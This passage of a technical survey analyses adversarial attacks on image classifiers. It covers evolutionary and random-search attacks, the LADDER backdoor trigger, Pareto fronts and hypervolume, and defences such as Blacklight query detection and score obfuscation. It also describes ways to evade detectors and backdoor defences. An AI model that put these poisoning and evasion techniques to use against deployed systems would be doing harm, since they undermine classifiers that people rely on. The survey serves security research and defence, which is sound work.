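| 1.0 | 99.04%, 96.88% | 100%, 32.10% | 100%, 42.41% |

At the smallest norm, the choice of frequency region makes a difference of about 50 points after processing. A stronger pattern doesn't make up for a bad region, since high-frequency noise with a norm of 1.0 still does much worse than low-frequency noise with a norm of 0.25. In low frequencies, raising the norm from 0.25 to 0.5 gains ten points after processing, but raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 gains only five, so each point requires roughly four times as large an increase in norm.

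LADDER's trigger has a norm of 0.32, which is between the norms in the first two rows. Linear interpolation between those rows gives low-frequency noise of that norm a success rate of about 89% before processing and 84% after. LADDER reached 99.99% before processing and either 82.52% or 90.23% after. The search therefore added an estimated 11 points before processing and between −2 and +6 points after. The effect after processing is too small to separate from the unexplained difference between LADDER's own two figures. The low-frequency limit thus seems to account for most of the trigger's resistance to processing, while the search seems to account for its near-perfect success at a small norm.

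The noise results also cast doubt on part of the ablation. The trigger from the success-only search has a norm of 2.94 but works only 11.42% of the time after processing, whereas low-frequency noise with a third of that norm works 96.88% of the time. The variants without the robustness objective could probably use the whole spectrum. If so, the drop from 82.52% to 24.94% reflects removing both the low-frequency limit and the objective.

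All nine cells come from a single noise pattern, and Liu and colleagues report no repeats. Another pattern could do much better or worse. Like the noise, the trigger from the 10-second search had not been tested on a network beforehand. It beat the weakest low-frequency noise by nearly nine points before processing, despite its smaller norm, but did 17 points worse after processing. The noise test and the main attack also used slightly different versions of ResNet18. A fairer comparison would train a network on each of many random low-frequency triggers, all with a norm of 0.32.

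### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo and colleagues reduce a front to one number, the adversarial hypervolume. Let $F(z)$ be the lowest margin that any perturbation of size $z$ can leave, counted as zero once the network is fooled. With sizes rescaled so that the largest, $\varepsilon$, becomes 1, the measure is

$$\mathrm{AH}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon}F(z)\,dz\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F\!\left(\frac{i\,\varepsilon}{N}\right).$$

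Guo and colleagues put the reference point for the hypervolume at (0, 0) instead of at a poor outcome, so the hypervolume is the area between the front and the origin, and a larger value means a more robust model. They run gradient-based attacks on each image at ten perturbation sizes, up to 8/255 under $l_\infty$ or 0.5 under $l_2$ for CIFAR-10, and average the results over the test set.

Suppose one network has margins of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 at four increasing sizes, and another has margins of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their hypervolumes are 0.40 and 0.16. A test at the largest size alone would favour the second network, because only the first is fooled there.

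On CIFAR-10 under $l_\infty$, an ordinary network had a hypervolume of 0.06, and the hardened networks had between 0.36 and 0.50. Hypervolume can also differ between networks that are about equally robust at a single perturbation size. Under $l_2$, two hardened ResNet-18 networks had robust accuracies (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) of 76.28% and 76.34%, but hypervolumes of 0.73 and 0.59. Guo and colleagues had trained the first network themselves, using a method intended to improve robustness across a range of sizes.

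The two measures can also give opposite results. When Guo and colleagues removed the synthetic images from their training data, robust accuracy under $l_\infty$ fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but the hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They attribute this to overconfidence.

For example, if a network with two classes has raw outputs that differ by 1, the margin between the two probabilities is 0.46. Doubling every raw output raises the margin to 0.76 and increases the hypervolume, but it doesn't change the labels or the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Comparing hypervolumes is therefore safe only between networks with similar confidence, or alongside robust accuracy, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

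### What a front can't show

A front is the output of one algorithm with one budget. Suzuki and colleagues state that they can't guarantee their solutions are globally optimal. Settings unrelated to the victim also change the result. When Liu and colleagues let LADDER alter more frequency bands without extending the search, the triggers were further from the ideal. With only one band, the triggers were too faint for the network to learn. A looser cap on the magnitudes spread the triggers over a wider range but slowed the search.

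Scionis and colleagues reduce the dependence on one algorithm by pooling many gradient attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. If one attack succeeds with perturbation norms of 0.2 and 0.9 on two images and another with 0.6 and 0.3, the pool keeps 0.2 and 0.3, a smaller average than either attack achieves alone. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. It still depends on the pool and the budget, so a new attack could lower it further.

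Every successful attack on a front proves that the model is vulnerable to a change of that size. The model may also be vulnerable below the front, where the search found no attacks, so the true front may be much closer to the origin. Scionis and colleagues point out that high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and the usual tests can't distinguish the two. A front that moves outward after hardening is ambiguous in the same way, since a defence that hinders the search without making the model more robust would produce the same movement.

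Adversarial hypervolume has this problem too, because Guo and colleagues assume that their gradient attack finds the best perturbation at every size. That is doubtful because, in their results, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 26.98% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, while Risse and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept about 1% at the same size. The different datasets and networks could explain the gap, but so could a weak attack, in which case the hypervolume of 0.31 is too high.

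A front for one image is also weak evidence about the whole model. The ResNet-18 with an average hypervolume of 0.73 had a standard deviation of 0.36 across test images, so a front like the one for Suzuki and colleagues' frog image could have looked very different for another photograph.

The norm on the other axis is a poor measure of what people notice. Liu and colleagues compared LADDER with FIBA, an attack that blends the frequencies of another image into the original. On CIFAR-10, FIBA's trigger has an $l_2$ norm nearly six times larger than LADDER's, but structural similarity, a measure they chose to reflect human vision, differs by only about 1%. They conclude that the similarity score is insensitive to small changes, but people might not notice them either. The study had no human participants, so it couldn't test this.

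(Their other example seems to be an error. On CelebA, they report an average norm of 0.79 for WaNet and an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. Both measures depend on the same squared differences, and for images of that size a norm of 0.79 implies at least 43 decibels. WaNet's figures for SVHN, the one dataset where its norm beat LADDER's, are inconsistent in the same way.)

A front measured on a surrogate may differ on the victim. For LADDER, only the success objective can shift, because the other two don't involve a network. Suppose two triggers have surrogate losses of 0.10 and 0.15 and norms of 0.30 and 0.25, so neither dominates. If their losses on the victim are 0.20 and 0.15, the second trigger dominates the first and there is no trade-off between them. Liu and colleagues' transfer tests can't show whether a whole front would stay the same, because they planted only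 the best trigger from each search and every ASR was above 99%.

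## Does multi-objective search beat weighted sums, random search and gradients?

Instead of running a multi-objective search, an attacker can combine the objectives into a weighted sum, improve a single candidate through random changes or, with access to a suitable network, follow gradients. A fair comparison would give each method the same access to the victim model, the same number of evaluations and equally careful tuning. Few published comparisons meet all three conditions.

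### LADDER's test of weighted sums

When Suzuki and colleagues introduced their multi-objective attack, most attacks combined their objectives in a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on backdoor triggers to justify LADDER. They minimised

$$\alpha\sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\|t\|_2$$

by gradient descent, where the sum covers clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images and the trigger $t$ starts as random noise in pixel space. They moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with ten repetitions at each value, and then sampled the range from 0.4 to 0.5 more finely, which is how they found the abrupt change between 0.425 and 0.475 and the scattered results at 0.45.

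The weighting alone could explain this. At $\alpha=0.425$, the attacker accepts up to 0.74 extra units of norm for each unit of loss removed ($0.425/0.575$), and at 0.475, up to 0.90. If nearly all the change falls between these two rates, the front is either almost straight, with a slope in that range, or bulges away from the origin. Even a perfect optimiser would then jump from one end of the front to the other. If the front is nearly straight, many triggers have almost the same total at the critical weight, so small random differences between runs determine which one the search returns.

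Gradient descent could produce the same scatter by getting stuck in different places. Running LADDER's evolutionary search on the weighted sum, or gradient descent with a cap on the norm, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The setup may also be at fault. Liu and colleagues first optimise the trigger with the network's weights fixed, and then train the network on the result. If they do this only once, the first step favours triggers that fool a network that hasn't been trained on them, which is the goal of an adversarial perturbation, not of a trigger. The formula also penalises the size of the pattern $t$, not the change to the image. Under Liu and colleagues' blending formula, a completely black pattern has a norm of zero, yet at a strength of 0.1 it darkens every pixel by 10%.

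They then plotted triggers from both methods against a preferred region of high success and a norm below 0.4. Most of LADDER's triggers were inside the region, and those from the weighted sum were far from it. But LADDER's selection rule uses preferred values for success and norm, which the weighted sum did not use. LADDER also searched low frequencies instead of pixels. The two methods therefore differ in formulation, optimiser, search space and use of preferences.

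LFBA tests the weighting better because it minimises a plain sum in the same low-frequency region that LADDER searches. Its triggers were only slightly stronger than LADDER's and survived image processing about as well. A weighted sum can evidently produce good triggers in a well-chosen search space.

### A cap instead of a weight

An attacker who doesn't know how to set a weight can cap one objective and minimise the other. For example, no weighted sum selects the middle of the three attacks with scores of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). A cap of 0.6 on the second objective excludes the first attack, which leaves the middle one with the lowest score on the first objective. Any Pareto-optimal attack is the best choice when the cap equals its own score on the capped objective, even if the front bulges away from the origin.

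*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, from January 2026, applies a softened version of this idea to a single noise pattern that should fool a network on most images. The attack is "float-coded", which means that each candidate is a list of real numbers, one for each colour value, where an earlier attack used whole numbers. The search maximises

$$\Gamma(\Delta)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\Delta\|-\varepsilon\big),$$

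where $\Gamma$ measures how often the pattern $\Delta$ causes misclassification, $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty and $\varepsilon$ is the cap on the norm. The cap shrinks from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. With a population of 50, each generation works as follows:

1. Score every pattern on a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, with a new batch every four generations.
2. Choose parents by tournament and build each child by taking every entry from one parent or the other.
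3. In some of the children, replace about 0.5% of the entries with new random values.
4. Set some entries to zero, unless the norm is already below the cap.
5. Discard all the parents.

The researchers added step 5 because, without it, a strong random pattern from the first generation stayed in first place for the whole run. Its children had smaller norms, but their success dropped too far for them to overtake it.

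The search used only GoogLeNet, whose accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6%. The same pattern lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and a vision transformer's from 81.1% to 58.2%. The norm fell from about 110 to about 40 but was still above the final cap, so the penalty acted as a weighted sum until the end. Gupta and colleagues' earlier attack, from 2024, lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% after 1,408 generations. Its mean squared error was 394, a typical change of about 20 brightness levels, compared with less than 50, or about 7 levels, for the new pattern.

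Both of these attacks have a single objective, so the improvement isn't evidence for or against a Pareto search. The 2026 paper didn't run one and relies instead on Gupta and colleagues, who had tried both formulations and preferred the capped one, arguing that an attacker gains little from making a perturbation fainter than the cap requires. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who knows the right cap in advance. One sentence in the 2026 paper reports that the Pareto version did better, but this contradicts the rest of the text and is probably a slip.

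### The same operators with one objective and with two

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023), at Delft University of Technology, made a much cleaner comparison in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*. Each candidate is a list of pixels to change, with a position and a new colour for each. Mutation adds pixels, deletes one, or adjusts the colours by differential evolution, each with probability one third.

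Pixel-SOO, the single-objective version, minimises the gap between the two highest class probabilities until the label changes, then maximises the probability of the wrong label. Pixel-MOO adds the number of changed pixels as a second objective and selects survivors by non-dominated sorting. The two versions share an encoding and mutation operators and differ mainly in how they choose survivors.

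In a first test on 50 images and five ImageNet networks, Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO both found an attack every time. Pixel-SOO needed fewer generations, while Pixel-MOO changed fewer pixels. *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* confirmed this pattern with 150 images, and the NSGA-II variant consistently changed the fewest pixels.

So the second objective works as intended, but Pixel-SOO has no objective that limits the number of changes. The follow-up study also tested a clean-up step, which randomly moves changed pixels back toward their original colours for as long as the label stays wrong. This reduced the changes further. A Pareto search should therefore have to beat a fast single-objective attack followed by this clean-up, with the clean-up's queries counted.

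Bartlett and colleagues also compared their attacks with BMI-FGSM, Lin and colleagues' method of evolving the signs of the gradient. With the same access and budget, BMI-FGSM struggled to fool any of the five networks. The small budget put it at a disadvantage, because it normally uses populations of hundreds and runs for thousands of iterations. It also changes every pixel slightly, whereas Bartlett's attacks can change a few pixels a lot. The result shows that Bartlett's attacks are more efficient at small budgets, but not that they are better when every attack has the same limit on how much it can change the image.

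### One candidate instead of a population

Random search keeps a single candidate, alters it, and accepts the new version only if it scores better. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, turned this into an attack that changes at most $k$ pixels:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and set each colour channel of each pixel to 0 or 1.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours and pick the same number of new ones, again with random extreme colours.
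3. Query the victim, and keep the new version if it lowers the margin.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller replacements until the label changes or the queries run out.

With $k=50$ and a fifth of the pixels replaced, a step restores 10 perturbed pixels, changes 10 others and leaves the remaining 40 perturbed pixels as they were. The attack always uses all $k$ pixels because larger changes should succeed sooner, so it does not search for the smallest attack.

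Croce and colleagues attacked networks on ImageNet with up to 10,000 queries per image. When the attack could change 150 of the 50,176 pixels, it fooled the network VGG every time, with an average of 171 queries and a median of 25. With a limit of 50 pixels, the results were as follows. The last two columns give the share of images that each network got wrong under attack, including those it already got wrong beforehand:

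| Attack | Access | Error, VGG | Error, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| CornerSearch (600,000 queries, 100 images) | Scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | Scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| PGD₀ with exact gradients | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| JSMA-CE with estimated gradients | Scores | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| JSMA-CE with exact gradients | White-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |

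Random search beat attacks that had far more access to the model. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to many entries, but an attacker with a pixel limit must choose a few pixels and change them drastically. JSMA-CE even did slightly worse with exact gradients than with estimated ones. So when an evolutionary attack beats a white-box attack under a pixel limit, the reason may be that gradients suit this discrete problem poorly, rather than that the evolutionary attack uses a population.

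The table contains no evolutionary attack. In Williams and Li's tests, the two-candidate SA-MOO changed fewer pixels than an adapted Sparse-RS but succeeded about as often.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) also abandoned the population in *BruSLeAttack*, although they had built the evolutionary attack SparseEvo. BruSLeAttack uses the victim's scores and a Bayesian algorithm. In general, a Bayesian search starts with a rough estimate of which choices are promising, uses it to propose a candidate, and revises the estimate after seeing the score. Sparse-RS gets no information from a rejected candidate except that it was worse. A population retains information as several good candidates, while a Bayesian search can retain it as an estimate that also draws on failures.

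Vo and colleagues report state-of-the-art success rates and query efficiency for BruSLeAttack on ImageNet, and they demonstrated the attack on Google Cloud Vision. In July 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* still treated BruSLeAttack as the strongest score-based attack that changes few pixels. That paper tested defences with limits of 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10, and 100 and 300 on ImageNet. *GreedyPixel* (2025) also used BruSLeAttack as the baseline for attacks with no limit on how much a pixel changes. It compared attacks with an $l_\infty$ limit of 4/255 separately, with at most 20,000 queries. This separation avoids the problem in the Delft comparison with BMI-FGSM.

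These single-candidate methods don't produce a front in one run, but an attacker can get one by repeating Sparse-RS with different values of $k$. Each run has a clear limit and needs no weights.

### Several losses and exact gradients

Multi-objective search doesn't have to be evolutionary. *MOS-Attack* uses white-box gradients to optimise its eight loss functions together. It keeps $K$ perturbations of one image within an $l_\infty$ limit and aims for

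$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\ \min_i\ \max_k\ f_i(\delta_k).$$

For each loss $f_i$, the formula takes the best value that any perturbation reaches, and the attack tries to raise the worst of these values. Suppose two perturbations score (5, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 3) on three losses, where higher is better for the attacker. The best values are 5, 4 and 3, so the attack next tries to raise the value for the third loss. The perturbations can specialise, and $K$ can be smaller than the number of losses.

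The maximum and minimum have corners where the gradient changes abruptly, so MOS-Attack replaces them with smooth approximations. For example, it replaces the maximum of several numbers $x_i$ with $\mu\log\sum_i e^{x_i/\mu}$, which is closer to the true maximum when $\mu$ is smaller.

The attack weights all eight losses equally, but their ranges differ so much that this is still a hidden choice of weights. One loss always lies between about 0.37 and 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. Losses with small values tend to have more influence on a minimum over all eight, even with equal weights.

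On 12 hardened CIFAR-10 networks, MOS-Attack with five perturbations raised the success rate by 1.85 to 3.51 percentage points over APGD-CE, a standard gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss with five restarts. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using several losses from the benefit of using better ones. A stricter baseline runs a separate attack on each of the eight losses and combines their results. MOS-Attack beat it by an average of only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10, or about two images in 10,000, and lost by 0.05 points on five ImageNet networks. MOS-Attack used five perturbations instead of eight, so it saved computation but did not meaningfully improve the success rate over this baseline.

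The losses conflict very little. On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of the adversarial examples in the analysis came close to the best value on all eight losses at once. Choosing good losses mattered more than having many. On one large network, the attack reached 33.51% both with all eight losses and five perturbations and with three carefully chosen losses and one perturbation. With three common losses and one perturbation, it reached 31.19%. Giving the best single loss the same number of restarts would show how much the combination adds.

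### Equal limits or equal success?

A test at one perturbation limit shows only one point on an attack's curve of success against visibility. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, show how misleading that can be. They studied transfer attacks, which follow gradients on a surrogate and then submit the result to other networks. At an $l_\infty$ limit of 16/255, four ordinary attacks and versions with their own modification, ST, gave these results:

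| Attack | ASR | LPIPS | ASR with ST | LPIPS with ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 32.3% | 0.128 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 44.2% | 0.198 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.262 | 75.2% | 0.213 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 95.7% | 0.257 |

LPIPS uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two images look, so a lower score is better for the attacker. PGD has the lowest score of the ordinary attacks, but it fails about two times in three. When Dai and colleagues varied the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 32/255, the stronger attacks matched PGD's success rate at much smaller limits, where their changes were less visible than PGD's.

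A fair comparison therefore matches attacks on either success or visibility and compares them on the other. At a success rate of about 63%, with a vision transformer as the surrogate, OPS with ST had an LPIPS of 0.042, while three attacks designed to be hard to see had between 0.156 and 0.320. If two attacks' curves of success against visibility cross, the better attack depends on the level chosen for the comparison, so researchers should report the whole curve.

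ST itself is a gradient method with a weighted sum inside a fixed limit. It minimises the negative of the classifier's loss plus $\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty$. The norm has no ordinary gradient wherever several entries tie for the largest, so Dai and colleagues rewrite it as

$$\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_{\|z\|_1\le\lambda}\ \sum_i \delta_i z_i .$$

For $\delta=(0.06,-0.02)$ and $\lambda=1$, the best $z$ is (1, 0), which puts all its weight on the largest entry and gives 0.06. The "primal" variable is the perturbation, and the "dual" variable $v$ plays the part of $z$. Each round works as follows:

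1. Compute a direction $u$ on the surrogate with the chosen attack.
2. Move the perturbation in the direction $u-v$ and clip it to the limit.
3. Add a multiple of the latest perturbation, extended slightly along its last move, to $v$.
4. Shrink $v$ if the sum of its absolute values exceeds $\lambda$.

When an entry stays large, $v$ accumulates a correction that pushes it back in step 2. The largest entry still usually ends at the limit, so the penalty usually doesn't reduce the norm it penalizes. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty leaves fewer entries at the limit, which would explain why the images look cleaner.

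Across seven attacks, ST lowered LPIPS by an average of 17% while keeping the success rate about the same. The advantage persisted when the limit was varied, so ST does more than weaken the attack. However, $\lambda$ was tuned separately for each attack, which gives ST an advantage. The gains were smaller when the surrogate was a vision transformer.

The reported success rates are averages over eight networks, including the surrogate. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, its 32% average would drop to about 22% on the seven unseen networks. Visibility was measured only with automatic metrics, not by human judges.

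Liu and colleagues' comparison of trigger norms may favor LADDER. Almost all the attacks they compared it with succeeded more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, but most used a preset strength, and a weaker version might have worked just as well. On success and norm alone, even the faintest high-frequency noise chosen without search in the same study dominates LADDER's trigger. LADDER has an advantage only after blurring or compression.

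### When is a population worth its cost?

For an attacker who needs one adversarial image within a known limit, a population is hard to justify. With 1,000 queries, a population of 50 gets 20 generations, while a single candidate gets 1,000 chances to improve in sequence. Wang and colleagues' LMOA used 10,000 queries to produce a front for one image. At an average of 171 queries, that would pay for 58 runs of Sparse-RS. (The two attacks limit different things, and Sparse-RS needs more queries when $k$ is smaller, so the real number would be lower.)

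The case for a population is stronger when the attacker wants many trade-offs and doesn't know the right limit in advance, provided that progress on one trade-off helps with its neighbours. The proper test is to give a series of separate searches, each with its own limit, the same total budget as the population search and compare the two fronts. A population is also easier to run in parallel, which saves time but not queries, because the attacker can test all the children in a generation at once, whereas each step of random search depends on the previous result.

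Crossover should be tested separately, because if combining members of the population doesn't help, the search is little more than several random searches run at once. Williams and Li removed crossover from SA-MOO, and performance did not drop. An attacker with white-box access should at least use the gradients, as Kim and colleagues' MoCo-EA does in its crossover.

Backdoor triggers are the most promising case for population-based search. Exact gradients are impractical, the attacker can test candidates in parallel on their own machines, and they don't know beforehand how best to balance success, visibility and robustness. But the 210 fine-tuning runs LADDER used could instead score 210 random low-frequency triggers in about the same seven minutes. If the best of those matched LADDER's trigger on all three objectives, the population-based search would have added nothing.

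## Which defences stop evolved inputs and triggers?

A defender can act on queries, on individual inputs and their scores, on the training data or on the trained model. Monitoring queries and distorting scores can stop a search for adversarial examples, but neither affects LADDER's trigger search, which never queries the victim model. To stop a trigger, the defender has to neutralise the poisoned images during training or repair the network that learned from them.

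### Recognising repeated queries

Nearly every query in an evolutionary attack is a slightly altered copy of the same photograph. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing past queries and looking for sequences that seem to be steps towards an adversarial example. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts of such a defence: a feature extractor that summarises each query, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the defender rejects it or bans the account.

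Comparing whole images is too slow. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million others. Their defence compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Round every colour value to a coarse level, which hides very small changes.
2. Write the image as one long list and turn every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for ImageNet) into a code. Changing any value in the run changes the code completely, and a secret number prevents the attacker from predicting it.
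3. Keep the top 50 codes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if it shares more than a set number of codes, such as 25, with any earlier query.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Two candidates in the one-pixel attack differ in at most two pixels, or six values. Each value belongs to at most 20 runs, so at most 120 runs (4%) differ, and about 48 of the 50 codes should match. Blacklight would flag the attack at its second query, and the first generation alone takes 400 queries. GenAttack also resubmits its best candidate unchanged, unless the attacker stores the score. The latent-space search of Nesmachnow and Toutouh would be harder to detect because it has no starting photograph, although its children still resemble their parents.

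Li and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector against five attacks, with up to 100,000 queries per image. It detected all of them, usually after two to six queries. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded. The earlier detector from Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of attack queries, partly because it reset itself after each detection, and the attacks still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. None of the five attacks is a genetic algorithm. The closest is NES, which uses an evolution strategy to estimate gradients.

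The defender clears the store every day or two to save space, so an attacker can wait for that before querying again. But if only one query per photograph gets through each day, GenAttack's median of 804 queries for CIFAR-10 would take more than two years.

Ordinary users can look like attackers, too. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight and their own detector on sequences of 50 queries. For ImageNet, each detector flagged this many of the 100 sequences of each type:

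| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

(They report an accuracy of 28% for the default settings, but these counts give about 53%.)

Their detector also first looks for similar queries. Once it has found at least 15, it tests whether the original class's score follows a pattern over time. An attacker bases each query on earlier scores, so scores tend to drift during an attack, while scores for camera stills should vary independently. That assumption may fail for some footage, since a car driving toward the camera could also make a score rise steadily.

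None of the attacks in these tests uses a population. In GenAttack, which does, 15 queries cover only two and a half generations and scores vary within each generation, so the drift might take longer to appear.

### Disguising the queries

Blacklight relies on runs of values that stay exactly the same after rounding. Lee and colleagues got a modified label-only attack past it by moving one random value in every run up or down by a full rounding step (50 brightness levels). In an ImageNet photograph, that changes about 3,000 of the 150,528 values. An attacker with GenAttack's CIFAR-10 limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels, could make these changes in queries but not in the final image, so they couldn't check beforehand whether the final image works.

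The OARS method, from *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), probes the detector to find how much random noise evades it, then adds that much noise to the queries of an existing attack. Lee and colleagues combined OARS with two label-only attacks, HSJA and Boundary Attack, and allowed 50,000 queries for each of 20 images per dataset. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, HSJA succeeded on 35% of images and Boundary Attack on 55%, but both failed on every CIFAR-10 image.

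Neither attack succeeded against the similarity check in Lee and colleagues' own detector, but with only 20 images, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. They randomised the rounding to make the check harder to evade, but a version without this randomness also stopped every attack. The improvement over Blacklight therefore probably comes from other changes, such as rounding to steps of 80 levels instead of 50.

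*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack with more varied queries. Blacklight detected none of its runs on ImageNet, compared with 95% to 100% for rival attacks. Lee and colleagues did not test this attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes a detector that builds a graph of how queries relate to earlier ones and judges the whole sequence instead of a single match. The paper reports that this detector is more robust than Blacklight, including against adaptive attacks.

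An attacker can also avoid repeated queries. The universal noise pattern from *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* evolved on one network and then fooled others. It needs one query per photograph, and each photograph is different.

### Noise and misleading scores

A defender can also answer every query but make the answers less useful, for example by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. Suppose two candidates have margins of 0.50 and 0.48, and the noise gives each measured margin a standard deviation of 0.05. The attack then picks the better candidate only about 61% of the time. Averaging 25 queries per candidate raises this to 92%, but the comparison takes 50 queries instead of two. An attack that always keeps its best candidate can also keep one with a lucky score for many generations unless the attacker tests that candidate again.

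Input noise can also change the labels of ordinary images. A defender can avoid this by altering only the scores after classification. The first version of AAA, a defence from 2022, reversed the order of margins within short intervals, so that a slightly better candidate looked worse. Attackers could beat it by preferring the higher margin. A later version, AAA-sine, mixes stretches where the reported margin rises with the true margin and stretches where it falls. *Dashed Line Defense* reports an attack that lowers the reported margin until it stalls, then raises it, and keeps alternating. This attack reduced accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

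The paper's own defence, DLD, cuts each interval of width $\tau$ into thin slices. If $L$ is the true margin and $B$ is the bottom of its interval, the attacker sees

$$B+h\tau+(1-h)(L-B)\quad\text{or}\quad B+h\tau-h(L-B),$$

depending on the slice, where $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\tau=1$, $h=0.3$ and slices of 0.1 that alternate between the two formulas, four candidates might look like this:

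| True margin | Formula | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | right | 2.105 |
| 2.45 | right | 2.165 |
| 2.35 | left | 2.545 |
| 2.25 | right | 2.225 |

If selection keeps two candidates, they are the two worst, with true margins of 2.65 and 2.45. Selecting for high visible margins instead would keep the two best here, but it would fail with other margins, and the attacker can't tell which case applies.

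However, the visible margin never leaves its interval. A candidate with a true margin of 1.85 would have a visible margin between 1 and 2, and so would beat all four. An evolutionary search with large mutations might therefore make progress where small steps fail. The defender can widen the intervals, but this distorts everyone's scores more.

On ImageNet, DLD outperformed both AAA and input noise, even under the adaptive attacks that worked best against it. But DLD never changes the predicted label, so it does nothing against SparseEvo or other label-only attacks.

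### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. It leaves fewer small perturbations that work, but doesn't hide information from the attacker. In Williams and Li's CIFAR-10 tests, SA-MOO's targeted success rate was about half as high on the adversarially trained network as on the standard one, but its untargeted success rate was only seven percentage points lower. A population search can therefore still succeed, especially if the attacker accepts any wrong label.

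According to *Dashed Line Defense*, adversarial training takes a lot of computation, lowers accuracy on clean images and often generalises poorly to new kinds of attack. But unlike query detection, it also works when an attacker searches on a surrogate model and sends only the finished image. Li and colleagues therefore suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training.

### LADDER against backdoor defences

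Liu and colleagues report that LADDER gets past three well-known defences:

- STRIP overlays random clean images on each incoming image. If the label hardly ever changes, a trigger is probably forcing it. LADDER's labels changed about as often as those of clean images because the overlays disrupted its faint low-frequency pattern.
- Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and flags the network if one class has an unusually small one. It looks for small, fixed patches, while LADDER's pattern covers the whole image. On all five datasets, LADDER's anomaly score stayed below the threshold of 2.
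- Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images barely activate. Benign accuracy fell faster than LADDER's success rate, so pruning ruined the network before it removed the backdoor.

LADDER did much worse against most of the newer defences. The tests used CIFAR-10 and several different networks, which is why the starting values vary:

| Defence | How it works | ASR before | ASR after | Benign accuracy, before and after |
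|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | Sorts images into clean and poisoned pools during training | 99.9% | 25.0% | 93.8%, 92.4% |
| CBD | Uses statistical relations to separate real features from the trigger's false link to the label | 97.5% | 5.2% | 85.3%, 86.6% |
| DBD | Learns features without labels, selects credible images, then fine-tunes | 100.0% | 0.0% | 94.1%, 90.9% |
| FIP | Repairs the trained network using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive its predictions are to its weights | 99.0% | 10.4% | 93.6%, 90.4% |
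| MOTH | Adds training that pushes classes apart, so a trigger needs a larger change | 98.3% | 0.8% | 93.3%, 90.1% |
| MM-BD | Looks for a class with unusually large margins in the raw outputs | 99.4% | 94.9% | 91.0%, 87.8% |

Liu and colleagues point out that these defences need access to the model or its training, while LADDER's attacker has neither. But they also assume that victims download poisoned data and train their own networks, which gives the victims that access. LADDER's resistance to blurring and compression doesn't protect it against these defences. Benign accuracy falls moderately, by about three percentage points, under DBD, FIP and MOTH, and rises slightly under CBD.

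The MM-BD result is unclear. The text groups MM-BD with MOTH as a defence that can detect and mitigate LADDER's trigger, but the table shows the trigger still working 94.9% of the time. The text may have named MM-BD by mistake instead of FIP, whose result it gives just before. It is also possible that MM-BD detected the backdoor and failed to remove it, but Liu and colleagues report no detection rate. (There is a smaller conflict for DBD, where the text gives an accuracy loss of roughly 12% and the table shows 3.2 points.)

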